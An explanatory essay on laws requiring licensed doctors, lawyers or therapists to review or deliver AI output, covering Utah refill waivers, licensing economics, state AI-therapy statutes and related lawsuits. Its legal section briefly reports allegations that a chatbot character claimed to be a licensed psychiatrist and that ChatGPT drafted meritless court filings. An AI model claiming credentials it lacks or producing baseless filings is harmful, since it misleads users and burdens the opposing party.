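# Requiring a licensed professional between AI and the public in law and medicine: what it protects and what it costs

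## What is a licensed intermediary, and what is the licence meant to guarantee?

A licensed intermediary requirement is a legal rule that a licensed person must review, sign, supervise or deliver an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output before the public may rely on it. In medicine that person is usually a doctor, who approves a diagnosis or prescription prepared by software. In law it is a lawyer, who takes responsibility for a contract or court filing. The rule comes from occupational licensing, a much older practice that makes it illegal to do certain work for others without the government's permission. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 20 per cent of American workers hold such a licence, and calculates that licensing laws covered only about 5 per cent of the workforce in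 1950. *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (OECD, 2024) reports that some form of professional regulation covers around 22 per cent of workers in the European Union.

Supporters of the requirement regard it as a safety check on a technology that makes mistakes, while critics see it as a fee added to cheap help and paid to the professionals who compete with it. Which view is more accurate depends largely on what the licensed person does, and that is easier to see in one example than in general.

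### One prescription, five arrangements

A sixty-year-old woman, for example, takes a daily tablet that has kept her blood pressure under control for three years. Her prescription runs out next week and she wants it renewed.

A doctor handling this alone opens the patient's chart and chooses what to look at, such as recent readings and blood tests. The doctor then asks whether the patient has felt dizzy or started any other medicine, and decides whether the same tablet at the same dose still makes sense. A doctor using AI does roughly the same, except that software has summarised the chart and perhaps flagged a clash with a painkiller the patient now takes. That doctor may read only the summary, but still asks the questions and makes the decision.

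Under case-by-case review, the software retrieves the patient's records, asks her the questions and recommends renewal, and a doctor sees that recommendation before it goes to the pharmacy. Under sampled review, the order goes straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor later looks at a share of the orders. If her renewal was a mistake, she already has the tablets by the time anyone notices, and if it fell outside the sample, it may go unnoticed. Sampling mainly protects later patients, by showing how often the system goes wrong. With AI alone, no licensed person looks at her renewal or at a sample of others like it.

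Several of these arrangements already exist in Utah. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements for the company Doctronic, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to step in. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics (2026), the software checks for red flags, drug interactions and reasons the patient should not take the drug. If it finds none, it sends the order to a pharmacy, typically for a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. It refers unusual cases to a clinician. Patients pay $4. Doctors review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, after which the software may act on its own in that class. In April 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which grants these temporary waivers,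 wrote that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill.

A second Utah agreement, with the company Legion Health, describes in more detail how one arrangement gives way to the next. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a doctor to review the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives them, and the rate of agreement between doctor and software must exceed 98 per cent. Doctors review the next 1,000 after the fact, with agreement required above 99 per cent, and then check a random sample each month.

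Even the most automated version relies on a licensed person at an earlier stage. The Doctronic programme covers only medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed, according to the health-law firm Hooper Lundy. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), the state body that licenses doctors, objected that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or second-rate treatment for months or years. On that view, a doctor signs a renewal to reconsider the treatment as well as to catch danger. This is a fair point, but it is a criticism of case-by-case review too, because a doctor who sees only a recommendation to renew and clicks "approve" has not reconsidered the treatment.

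### Licence, certification, registration

In a chapter on licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) set out the standard vocabulary, which distinguishes three levels of control. Registration requires people who do a certain kind of work to put their names on an official list, and nobody who is willing to sign up can be refused. Friedman's example is the taxi driver, whose number lets a robbed passenger identify him. Certification confirms that a person has certain skills but leaves everyone else free to do the same work. In most American states of Friedman's day, anyone could keep accounts for a fee, but only those who had passed an examination could call themselves certified public accountants. Licensing makes it illegal to do the work without a licence, and anyone who does so risks a fine or jail.

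Doing reserved work without the required licence is an offence called unauthorised practice. To define it, a legislature has to say which work it reserves and for whom. A licence's scope of practice is the list of tasks it permits, together with any duty to work under someone else's supervision. A dentist's licence, for instance, permits more than a dental hygienist's. The OECD also describes a milder form of licensing, in which an unlicensed employee may do regulated work if a fully licensed professional supervises. The licensed intermediary requirement looks much like this older rule, with software in the employee's place.

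Certification can become licensing with little change in wording. When California began regulating psychologists in 1958, it protected only their title, so anyone could do the work under another name (Haupt 2019, *Licensing Knowledge*). The state later defined "the practice of psychology" and reserved it for licence holders, citing the harm that unqualified practitioners could do.

These licences also belong to individuals. Carollo and colleagues contrast them with business licences, which attach to a firm, and note that an occupational licence usually requires its holder to demonstrate competence, for example by passing an examination. A company that builds a medical AI therefore cannot apply for a doctor's licence on the software's behalf and has to find a licensed doctor or get a waiver.

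### Information and advice

Licensing laws let anyone publish general information about medicine or law, such as a book on high blood pressure or a web page explaining how many days a tenant has to answer an eviction notice. The work reserved for licensed professionals begins, roughly, when someone applies that knowledge to one person's situation, such as by telling a tenant that the notice is defective and that they should file a particular answer by Thursday.

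American courts have drawn the line between professional advice and other speech in free-speech cases, because a law against giving advice is on its face a law against speaking. Haupt, a law professor who defends licensing against such challenges, relies on Justice Byron White's concurring opinion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). White wrote that someone practises a profession when he or she "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment in the light of that client's needs. Haupt adds that professional advice draws its authority from the discipline's body of knowledge, and that clients rely on it because they know less than the adviser. She contrasts a doctor with a tour guide, whose information a visitor could just as well get from a guidebook. Where the line is hard to draw, she suggests asking whether the speaker owes the listener a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty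 and care) or can be sued for malpractice.

Whether a chatbot's reply counts as advice depends on which part of this test one applies. Suppose the woman with the expiring prescription types in her last five readings, her age, the tablet she takes and the fact that her ankles have started to swell. The reply addresses her ankles and her tablet. It is as individual as anything in White's opinion, and it draws on the same medical literature a doctor would use. But no person has taken her affairs in hand, and it is at best unclear who owes her a duty of loyalty. The reply is advice if judged by its content, but it may be no more than an interactive book if judged by the relationship.

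The product does not settle the matter either, because the same software gives general information when a user asks what a drug does and something close to a consultation when she describes her symptoms, often within one conversation. A publisher can decide in advance that a book will address no reader in particular, but a chatbot's developer can do that only by making the software refuse personal questions.

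Haupt wrote before chatbots of this kind existed, when her opponents pointed to search engines. She quotes the economists Alex Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen, who held that wider access to information had left many theories about ignorant buyers out of date. She replied that information differs from knowledge, since someone still has to interpret search results for the case at hand. That reply works well against search engines but is weaker against software that does the interpreting. The remaining concerns are whether the interpretation is reliable and whether anyone must take responsibility for it.

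### Where the law can put a human

A rule that "a human must be involved" can mean different things. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sorts such rules by what they specify. The categories and general examples below are Rinehart's, except for the prescription example, which is added here.

- Who may act. Only a licence holder may do the work. Rinehart regards this as the strongest exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify independently. Only a licensed prescriber may issue the renewal.
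- Humans must be involved. A certain number of people must be there, as with the two crew members on an American freight train. A clinic would have to keep a clinician on duty while the software ran.
- Who decides. Software may recommend, but only a person may issue the decision that counts in law. This is case-by-case review.
- Who controls the machine. A person must occupy the controlling role even if there is little to do in it, like the pilots of a mostly automated flight. A doctor would oversee the renewal system and could shut it off, without seeing each case.
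- Who bears responsibility. A named person answers for the result, as corporate officers do when they certify regulatory filings. A doctor would be accountable for the renewals whether or not she had looked at them.

A signature does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. It may record that the signer made the decision, or only that the signer will answer for it, so a statute that just requires a doctor's signature can be satisfied by someone who did little of the deciding. Utah's phases also move between the categories. Doctors make the decision while they review each refill in advance, but once they check monthly samples, their job is closer to controlling the machine.

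Rinehart argues more broadly that removing a licensing barrier achieves little if another statute still requires a human decision. He counts seven states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in insurers' decisions about coverage or reimbursement.

### Why a licence might help

The usual economic defence of licensing starts from Akerlof's (1970) account of the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Sellers know the quality of their cars but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

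He gave a numerical example in which the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, *x*, and a buyer values the same car at 1.5*x*, so every sale would leave both better off. But at any price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality *p*/2, which buyers value at only 0.75*p*. Buyers will not pay *p* for it, whatever *p* is, so no cars are sold.

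The OECD classes professional services as credence goods, meaning that the average buyer cannot judge their quality even afterwards. A used car's owner eventually learns what she bought, but a patient with high blood pressure who sees that her readings are fine still can't tell whether another drug would have suited her better. Akerlof listed the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that reduce buyers' uncertainty about quality, alongside guarantees, brand names and restaurant chains.

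Leland, in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), examined one remedy, a legal minimum of quality. Akerlof's example can be used to illustrate how it can work. Suppose the law bans every car below some quality *L*. At price *p*, the average car on offer has quality (*L* + *p*)/2 and buyers value it at 0.75(*L* + *p*), which covers the price as long as *p* is no higher than 3*L*. With a floor of 0.4, cars of quality up to 1.2 sell. With a floor of two-thirds, every car above the floor sells and, if buyers have enough money, the market yields 89 per cent of the gains it would yield if buyers knew each car's quality. With a floor of 1.5, the figure drops to 44 per cent, because the law bans many middling cars that were worth buying.

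A minimum standard can rescue a market, but setting it too high can undo much of the benefit. Leland found that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases, though they are not generally the best possible solution, and that a profession left to set its own standard is likely to set it too high. A stricter standard means fewer competitors and higher fees for existing members, while the loss falls on people outside the profession.

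According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of the model, a minimum standard does most good where buyers care a lot about quality, demand does not fall much as prices rise, and quality is cheap to supply. Medicine probably meets the first two conditions but fails the third, since training a doctor is expensive. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that lemons markets are a general phenomenon but found that a minimum standard may or may not improve them. Justifying a licence therefore requires knowing what the standard costs, as well as showing that patients can't judge doctors.

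Another defence of licensing is that it encourages effort. Even a capable professional may cut corners that the client cannot see, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treated a licence as a compulsory investment in training and showed that higher levels of training ease this problem. The intuition is that good work takes a well-trained person less effort, so they gain less by skimping. But licensing tends to help clients who value quality highly at the expense of those who don't, such as someone who would happily take a slightly less reliable renewal for $4. It can raise total welfare only if clients cannot observe the training themselves.

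### Friedman's case against it

Friedman chose medicine as his main example because he thought the case for licensing was strongest there, but still concluded that the state should abolish medical licensing.

He accepted in principle that licensing could be justified by harm to third parties, since an incompetent doctor might start an epidemic. He gave little weight to the claim that patients cannot choose well for themselves. If they lack information, he argued, certification would solve the problem, because the state can tell people who has passed the examination and leave them free to choose someone who hasn't. By this reasoning, the state has less reason to intervene in the renewal of a blood-pressure prescription, where a mistake mostly hurts the patient, than in the prescription of an antibiotic, where careless use breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people.

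His other objections concern what licensing does in practice. Members of a trade care intensely about its rules, while customers hardly care about them, so the trade ends up controlling entry. The profession then insists on the highest technical standard even if some people go without. Friedman describes a lawyers' meeting where a speaker asked whether it would not be absurd to ban any car below the standard of a Cadillac, and an audience member replied that the country could afford nothing but Cadillac lawyers. He says that judging the quality of care only by the patients who receive it is like judging a treatment by its survivors. He also claims that the definition of medical practice keeps widening to include tasks that technicians could do perfectly well, but he relied on what others had told him and admitted that he could not list the examples fully.

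The historical record supports part of this. Carollo and colleagues traced the rules for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020 and found that licensing eventually replaced more than half of all certification and registration policies, and that states seldom repealed a licence. Friedman had predicted this shift. But they also found that states licensed riskier occupations more often and earlier, which is hard to explain if licensing is purely a racket. Certification also has drawbacks that Friedman passed over. In Shapiro's model, it can push professionals to train too much merely to impress clients, to the point where certification does worse than licensing.

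Driving out frauds does not necessarily benefit clients either. In *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2018) modelled a market in which some sellers deliver nothing they promise. In the model, standards and disclosure rules both drove out these charlatans but left consumers worse off, because the remaining sellers faced less competition. This result is theoretical and need not hold everywhere, but it concerns scarce skills in high demand, which is a reasonable description of medicine and law.

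### Doing the work and checking the machine

The arguments so far, for and against, assume that the licence holder does the work. The US Supreme Court assumed the same when it upheld medical licensing in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). According to Haupt, the Court treated the licence as evidence that a person offering services as a physician has the necessary learning and skill. That evidence is indirect. The OECD observes that regulation of this kind typically checks inputs such as training and qualifications, not the quality of the service itself. Friedman argued that an examination passed twenty or thirty years ago hardly assures quality now.

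Case-by-case review instead requires the licence holder to notice when a machine has done the work wrongly. This skill overlaps with the ability to do the work, since a person who knew nothing about blood pressure could not check a renewal. But a doctor doing the job herself decides which facts to gather, whereas a reviewer gets a finished recommendation and the facts the software retrieved. If the software missed last month's kidney test, the screen may not show that anything is missing. In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, Haupt writes that a properly licensed professional who does not understand the technology is not qualified to supervise it. She nevertheless thought that licensing the supervisors would be enough for the time being because AI then seldom gave advice on its own, which is no longer the case.

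A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong and *c* the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and puts right. Let *f* be the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer changes into wrong ones, which are false corrections. The share of wrong answers that reach the public is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI errs in 2 per cent of renewals and doctors catch half of those errors. If doctors make no false corrections, review cuts the error rate to 1 per cent. If they also wrongly change 1 per cent of the correct answers, the error rate is 1.98 per cent, and the patient has paid for a review that barely reduced it. It therefore matters to measure both the share of errors caught (*c*) and the share of correct answers spoiled (*f*), neither of which can be learned from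 a medical or law licence.

The agreement rate in Utah's contract with Legion Health doesn't show whether doctors are checking the software's work either. Agreement above 98 per cent in 250 cases allows at most four disagreements. Software that is nearly always right will pass, but so will mediocre software if the doctor approves whatever appears on the screen. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it as they would their own work, a habit known as automation bias, and the stronger it is, the better the software looks on this measure. A regulator could separate the two explanations by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the doctors catch.

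Prescribing still takes a licensed physician and appearing in court still takes a licensed attorney, but Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that licensing regimes lack terms for what a credential asserts when the substance of an act came from somewhere other than the licence holder. Aviation has at least a partial answer, since some aircraft require a separate type rating in addition to a pilot's certificate. Lovén suggests that a credential could likewise cover a particular way of working with AI, and notes that medicine and law have not yet systematically worked out what that credential would look like.

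## Where does the law now require a licensed human?

In the United States, the states license doctors, lawyers and therapists, so most of the new rules about AI and licensed professionals come from state legislatures. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* that Congress has yet to pass significant legislation on the subject. The states have concentrated on chatbot therapy, insurers' refusals to pay for care, and software presented as a licensed professional. For most legal advice, the older ban on unauthorised practice is still the main rule.

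### AI therapy

News coverage usually overstates the number of states that ban AI therapy chatbots, putting it at seven. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. But the new statutes in Colorado and Tennessee mostly restrict what companies may claim about such a chatbot and, in Colorado, how therapists may use one.

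Several other states have modelled their laws on Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025. The Act forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health.

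The Act also limits what the professional may delegate to AI. A psychologist may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and routine messages about appointments. She may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress and finding referrals. She remains fully responsible for the AI's output. If she records or transcribes a session, she must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get written consent, which the client cannot give by accepting general terms of use.

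She may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or hold any therapeutic communication with a client, a term that covers offering reassurance or empathy in response to distress. AI may draft a treatment plan, but only if she reviews and approves it. Case-by-case review is therefore enough for a plan and not enough for a conversation. If software chatted with her client on Tuesday night and she read every word on Wednesday morning, she would still have broken the law. (Physicians fall outside the Act's definition of a licensed professional, so these limits do not seem to bind psychiatrists.)

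Illinois's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes a statement that the law aims to protect providers' jobs as well as patients.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. The last exemption probably matters most for general-purpose chatbots. When someone writes to ChatGPT about a panic attack, its maker can argue that it is not offering therapy. A company that builds a tool for panic attacks, tests it and sells it as treatment cannot argue this. So the Act may restrict that company more than it restricts the makers of the chatbots people in distress already use.

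The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in force since July, sets similar limits. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, it exempts AI used only in approved research or authorised by certain federal health agencies. Violations may count as unfair trade practices, and a licensing board may discipline the professional.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) follows the Illinois structure but is less strict. It defines therapy as diagnosing or treating, without mentioning improving, and exempts tools that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed and cleared. AI may hold a therapeutic conversation if a professional has already taken on the client, the client consents, and the professional keeps "reasonable therapeutic oversight". The professional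 is responsible for clinical judgement but not for the vendor's algorithms or outputs. The bill's text sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, so a company selling unlicensed AI therapy would face an investigation by the state's health office but no stated fine.

In Vermont the human need not hold a licence. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires a "mental health professional", and the definition includes peer support providers and psychotherapists who are only on a state roster, so registration, in Friedman's sense, is enough. The professional may use AI tools that comply with federal health-privacy law if he or she "reviews and approves any mental health services". Vermont's enforcement is stronger than Illinois's in one respect, because private parties as well as the Attorney General can sue a company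 under the state's Consumer Protection Act.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, in force since August 2026, allows AI to take part in a therapeutic conversation only while the therapist is also taking part in real time. It states that reviewing the exchange afterwards does not count. As introduced, the bill would also have made it unlawful for anyone to offer psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it, but the final act omits that clause. The act forbids anyone to present an AI system as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed person. It does not restrict wellness tools that neither diagnose nor treat disorders and that carry a clear disclaimer.

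Nevada is stricter than Illinois in one way and looser in another. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. A therapist's supervision does not make such AI legal, since therapists may use AI only for administrative tasks. Companies face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation, and clinicians face discipline by their boards. But the ban does not seem to cover a general chatbot not programmed for therapy, as long as its maker does not suggest that it can provide such care.

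Utah's 2025 law permits mental-health chatbots without requiring a licensed professional, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app company. The law requires the chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bars companies from selling what users type, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

California nearly joined the strict states, but its governor vetoed SB 903. The bill would have barred companies from offering therapy through a companion chatbot and limited licensed professionals to administrative and supplementary uses of AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*. Its sponsors included the state's associations of psychologists and family therapists, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The Assembly passed it by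 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records the veto on 30 September 2026.

### Insurance denials

Many treatments need prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives them. Insurers increasingly use AI to process authorisation requests, and several states now require a clinician to be involved in any decision to deny one.

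The laws differ in how much the clinician has to do. In Georgia, from January 2027, a licensed healthcare provider must review and approve any adverse decision that AI produces. Washington lets only licensed or qualified health professionals make such a decision, and forbids insurers to rely solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care. Utah, also from January 2027, requires the professional to use independent medical judgement that the software's recommendation does not dictate. Indiana's law concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower rate than the provider billed. An insurer may not downcode a claim based on AI alone, without a health professional's review of the patient's record.

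Utah's law requires more than Georgia's on paper, but a regulator looking at a signed denial would struggle to tell whether the reviewer used independent judgement or just clicked a button. Reporting duties may be more useful. Silverboard and colleagues describe a Maryland law that requires insurers to report each quarter how many adverse decisions they made and whether AI was involved, and lets the insurance commissioner investigate a significant rise. Washington also requires insurers to report how many requests they denied with AI's help.

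As Silverboard and colleagues summarise these laws, none requires a clinician to sign off when an insurer approves coverage. Georgia expressly allows AI to take part in decisions. Unlike the therapy statutes, which put a licensed human between a patient and help, these laws require human review before an insurer refuses coverage. The insurer, which saves money when it refuses, pays for that review. The complaint that licensed intermediaries keep cheap help from people who need it therefore has much less force here.

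### Software that claims a licence

Other laws do not require a licensed person, but they forbid presenting software as one. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing bans on false healthcare titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. Advertising and chatbot replies may not imply that a licensed person is providing the care, and the relevant licensing board can act on each use of a forbidden term. The law covers only health professions, so it does not apply to a chatbot presented as a lawyer.

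Some laws restrict who may use a professional title but let anyone do the work, as California's first law on psychologists did. According to LexBlog, Tennessee's law only prohibits those who develop or deploy an AI system from advertising or representing that it "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional", and private parties can sue. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, most of which take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that these laws commonly ban false claims about licensed services. Delaware's HB 191 bars nonhuman entities from holding a licence as a physician, physician assistant or nurse, and from using those titles.

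New York's proposed S7263 would go further. Its summary describes liability for chatbots "impersonating certain licensed professionals", and its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that a chatbot claiming to be a doctor should meet the same standard as a person making that claim. But the bill would also apply to chatbots restrictions that existing law places on unlicensed people, according to Mondaq's *Artificial advice real liability*. Anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and telling users they are talking to AI would be no defence.

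The Bloomberg Government commentary *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that New York's bill reaches far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The objection is a good one, because a company can fairly easily stop its chatbot from calling itself a lawyer, but not from answering a tenant who describes her eviction notice. A company facing damages might choose to block the whole subject. In March 2026 the bill reached the last stage before a Senate vote. It went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and has not become law.

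### How the older law reaches AI

Unauthorised-practice statutes predate chatbots, and they forbid *persons* to practise without a licence. Software is not a legal person, but the company that runs it is, so a prosecutor or plaintiff has to argue that the company practises through its software. Nevada's drafters avoided this difficulty by asking whether the service would count as professional practice if a human provided it. The older offence still applies alongside the new law, and WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada passes law limiting AI use for mental and behavioral healthcare* (2025) warns companies that unlicensed practice is often a crime.

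Courts have found that companies selling software much simpler than a chatbot were practising law without a licence. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled this way against the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, which produced wills and leases from a user's answers. The Texas legislature quickly exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a seller of bankruptcy software had practised law in California, partly because the program chose which legal exemptions to claim for the customer. A chatbot makes many more such choices than either program did. If courts follow *Reynoso*, a company's best protection may be an exemption like the one in Texas, but few legislatures have passed one.

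*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, tests the argument on a chatbot. The Japanese insurer's American arm alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman try to undo the settlement of her disability claim and drafted filings with no legal merit. It accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement contract and abusing the court process, and asks for $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI has called the complaint meritless. Licensing is usually justified as a way to protect clients from bad advice. The case fits that justification awkwardly, because the plaintiff is the woman's opponent, which had to pay lawyers to answer her.

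Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, in May 2026 over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI only therapy and tightens data broker rules* describes the suit as the first known case of a state medical licensing authority using its professional practice statute against an AI platform over a chatbot's conduct. Pennsylvania's case is simpler than Nippon Life's because the state can point to a false claim of a licence, whereas Nippon Life has to persuade a court that the answers themselves amounted to legal practice. But a win for Pennsylvania would also settle less, because a company could comply by stopping its characters from claiming credentials.

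The Federal Trade Commission's action against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", was about advertising, though people often cite it as a third case of this kind. The Commission alleged in 2024 that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's and had employed no lawyers to check it. The final order of early 2025 required the company to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. The Commission did not find that DoNotPay had practised law without a licence, and the order would allow a company that could prove the claim to make it.

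### Company rules and a federal bill

AI companies have written requirements for a licensed intermediary into their own terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, treats law, healthcare and insurance as high-risk fields. A business that uses Claude to advise consumers in these fields must have a qualified professional review the output first and disclose that it used AI.

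These are contract terms, which the companies enforce mainly by cutting off access. They affect ordinary users less than they may appear to. When the 2025 wording drew attention, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed, and someone who asks it about her own lease or blood pressure still gets an answer with no professional involved.

Federal law requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner licensed to prescribe. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced that January, would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on introduction. Even if Congress passed it, it would change nothing in states that did not opt in. Utah, which already waives its rules for refills, might opt in, while Delaware has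 just legislated in the opposite direction.

### Europe and England

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not require the overseer to hold a licence. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement addresses the skill of checking a machine more directly than an American licence does, although the Act sets no test for that skill.

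High-risk systems include many medical devices and tools that help judges research and apply the law, but generally not chatbots that advise tenants. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists, such as tools for judges, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and to August 2028 for regulated products.

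England and Wales reserve much less legal work than American states do. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone may charge for legal advice outside these activities, so a company can sell AI advice on an employment contract without a solicitor, but it needs an authorised person to conduct a client's court case.

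| Rule | Who must act | At what point | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Licensed therapist | Conducts every therapeutic conversation; approves AI-drafted plans | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Maine therapy act | Licensed professional | Conducts therapy; approves AI-drafted plans | Possible unfair trade practice; board discipline |
| Rhode Island therapy act | Licensed professional or provider | Decides treatment; oversees AI conversations with existing clients | No stated fine except for confidentiality breaches |
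| Vermont therapy act | Mental health professional, who may be only rostered | Reviews and approves services | Suits by the Attorney General or private parties; professional discipline |
| Colorado therapy act | Therapist | Takes part in AI conversations in real time; approves plans | Professional discipline |
| Nevada AB 406 | Human therapist, with AI for administration only | Throughout direct care | Up to $15,000 per violation for companies; board discipline for clinicians |
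| Georgia insurance law (from 2027) | Licensed healthcare provider | Before an AI-produced denial takes effect | Action by the insurance regulator |
| California AB 489 | Nobody, if the AI implies no healthcare licence | In advertising and in the AI's replies | Action by the relevant licensing board |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Nobody, if no one presents the AI as a qualified professional | In advertising and other public claims | $5,000 per violation; private suits |
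| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Trained person with authority to intervene; no licence needed | While a high-risk system is in use | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| England and Wales, reserved activities | Authorised person, such as a solicitor | When carrying out one of six activities | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |

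## What does licensing cost, and does it raise quality?

All of these rules build on licences that existed long before AI. Economists have spent decades measuring what such licences cost and whether they improve the work clients get, but most of the evidence comes from occupations that only some states license, such as electrician and optician.

### How many people hold a licence, and what it pays

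Estimates of the share of workers who are licensed vary with the method, and the 20 per cent given earlier is at the low end. The labour economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that state licensing laws covered 25 per cent of American jobs by the early 2010s, and local and federal licences brought the total to 29 per cent, according to the OECD. In 2013 the share ranged from 12 per cent of workers in South Carolina to 33 per cent in Iowa. The OECD also cites a White House estimate that about two-thirds of the growth in licensing came from licensing more occupations, and the rest from employment shifting towards fields like healthcare that already required licences.

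Licensed workers also earn more than comparable unlicensed workers. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) uses survey data from 44 countries to estimate the difference at 6 to 19 per cent, depending on the method of comparison.

Part of that premium may reflect skill, and part has to cover the cost of training, so not all of it should be read as an overcharge. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) found that licensed Americans earn about 30 per cent more than unlicensed ones on average. But licensed workers are also older and better educated, and the gap falls to about 16 per cent between people of similar background in the same occupation and state. Even that comparison misses differences that surveys don't record. A careful, quick-learning electrician, for example, is more likely to pass the licensing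 exam and would probably earn more than other electricians even if unlicensed. Someone who spends an extra year qualifying must also earn more afterwards to break even.

### Licensed in one state but not in the next

State licensing rules differ in ways that look fairly arbitrary. *The (negative) value of a job license* (Clement, 2020) notes that two states require a licence for logging, while 43 require one to fish for a living. Dental assistants need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin.

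Kleiner and Soltas used these disagreements to compare states instead of individuals. If dental assistants earn more in Minnesota than in Wisconsin, that may be because wages are higher there in general. So they took the gap between the states for one occupation, subtracted the gap for other occupations, and attributed the rest to the licence. Their data came from a government survey of more than 620,000 workers in 483 occupations between 2015 and 2018. Licensing laws rarely match the survey's occupational categories, so Kleiner and Soltas measured licensing by the share of workers in each occupation and state who said they held a licence.

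They estimate that going from no licensing to full licensing raises an occupation's hourly wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but cuts employment by 29 per cent. Workers also have 0.4 more years of schooling on average and start about 1.1 years later.

The wage estimate stayed between 12 and 17 per cent across different methods. Employment fell by half among people who often change occupation and hardly changed among people who seldom do, but the wage estimate was about the same for both groups. If licensing raised average pay mainly by driving out weaker workers, the two groups' wage estimates should have differed.

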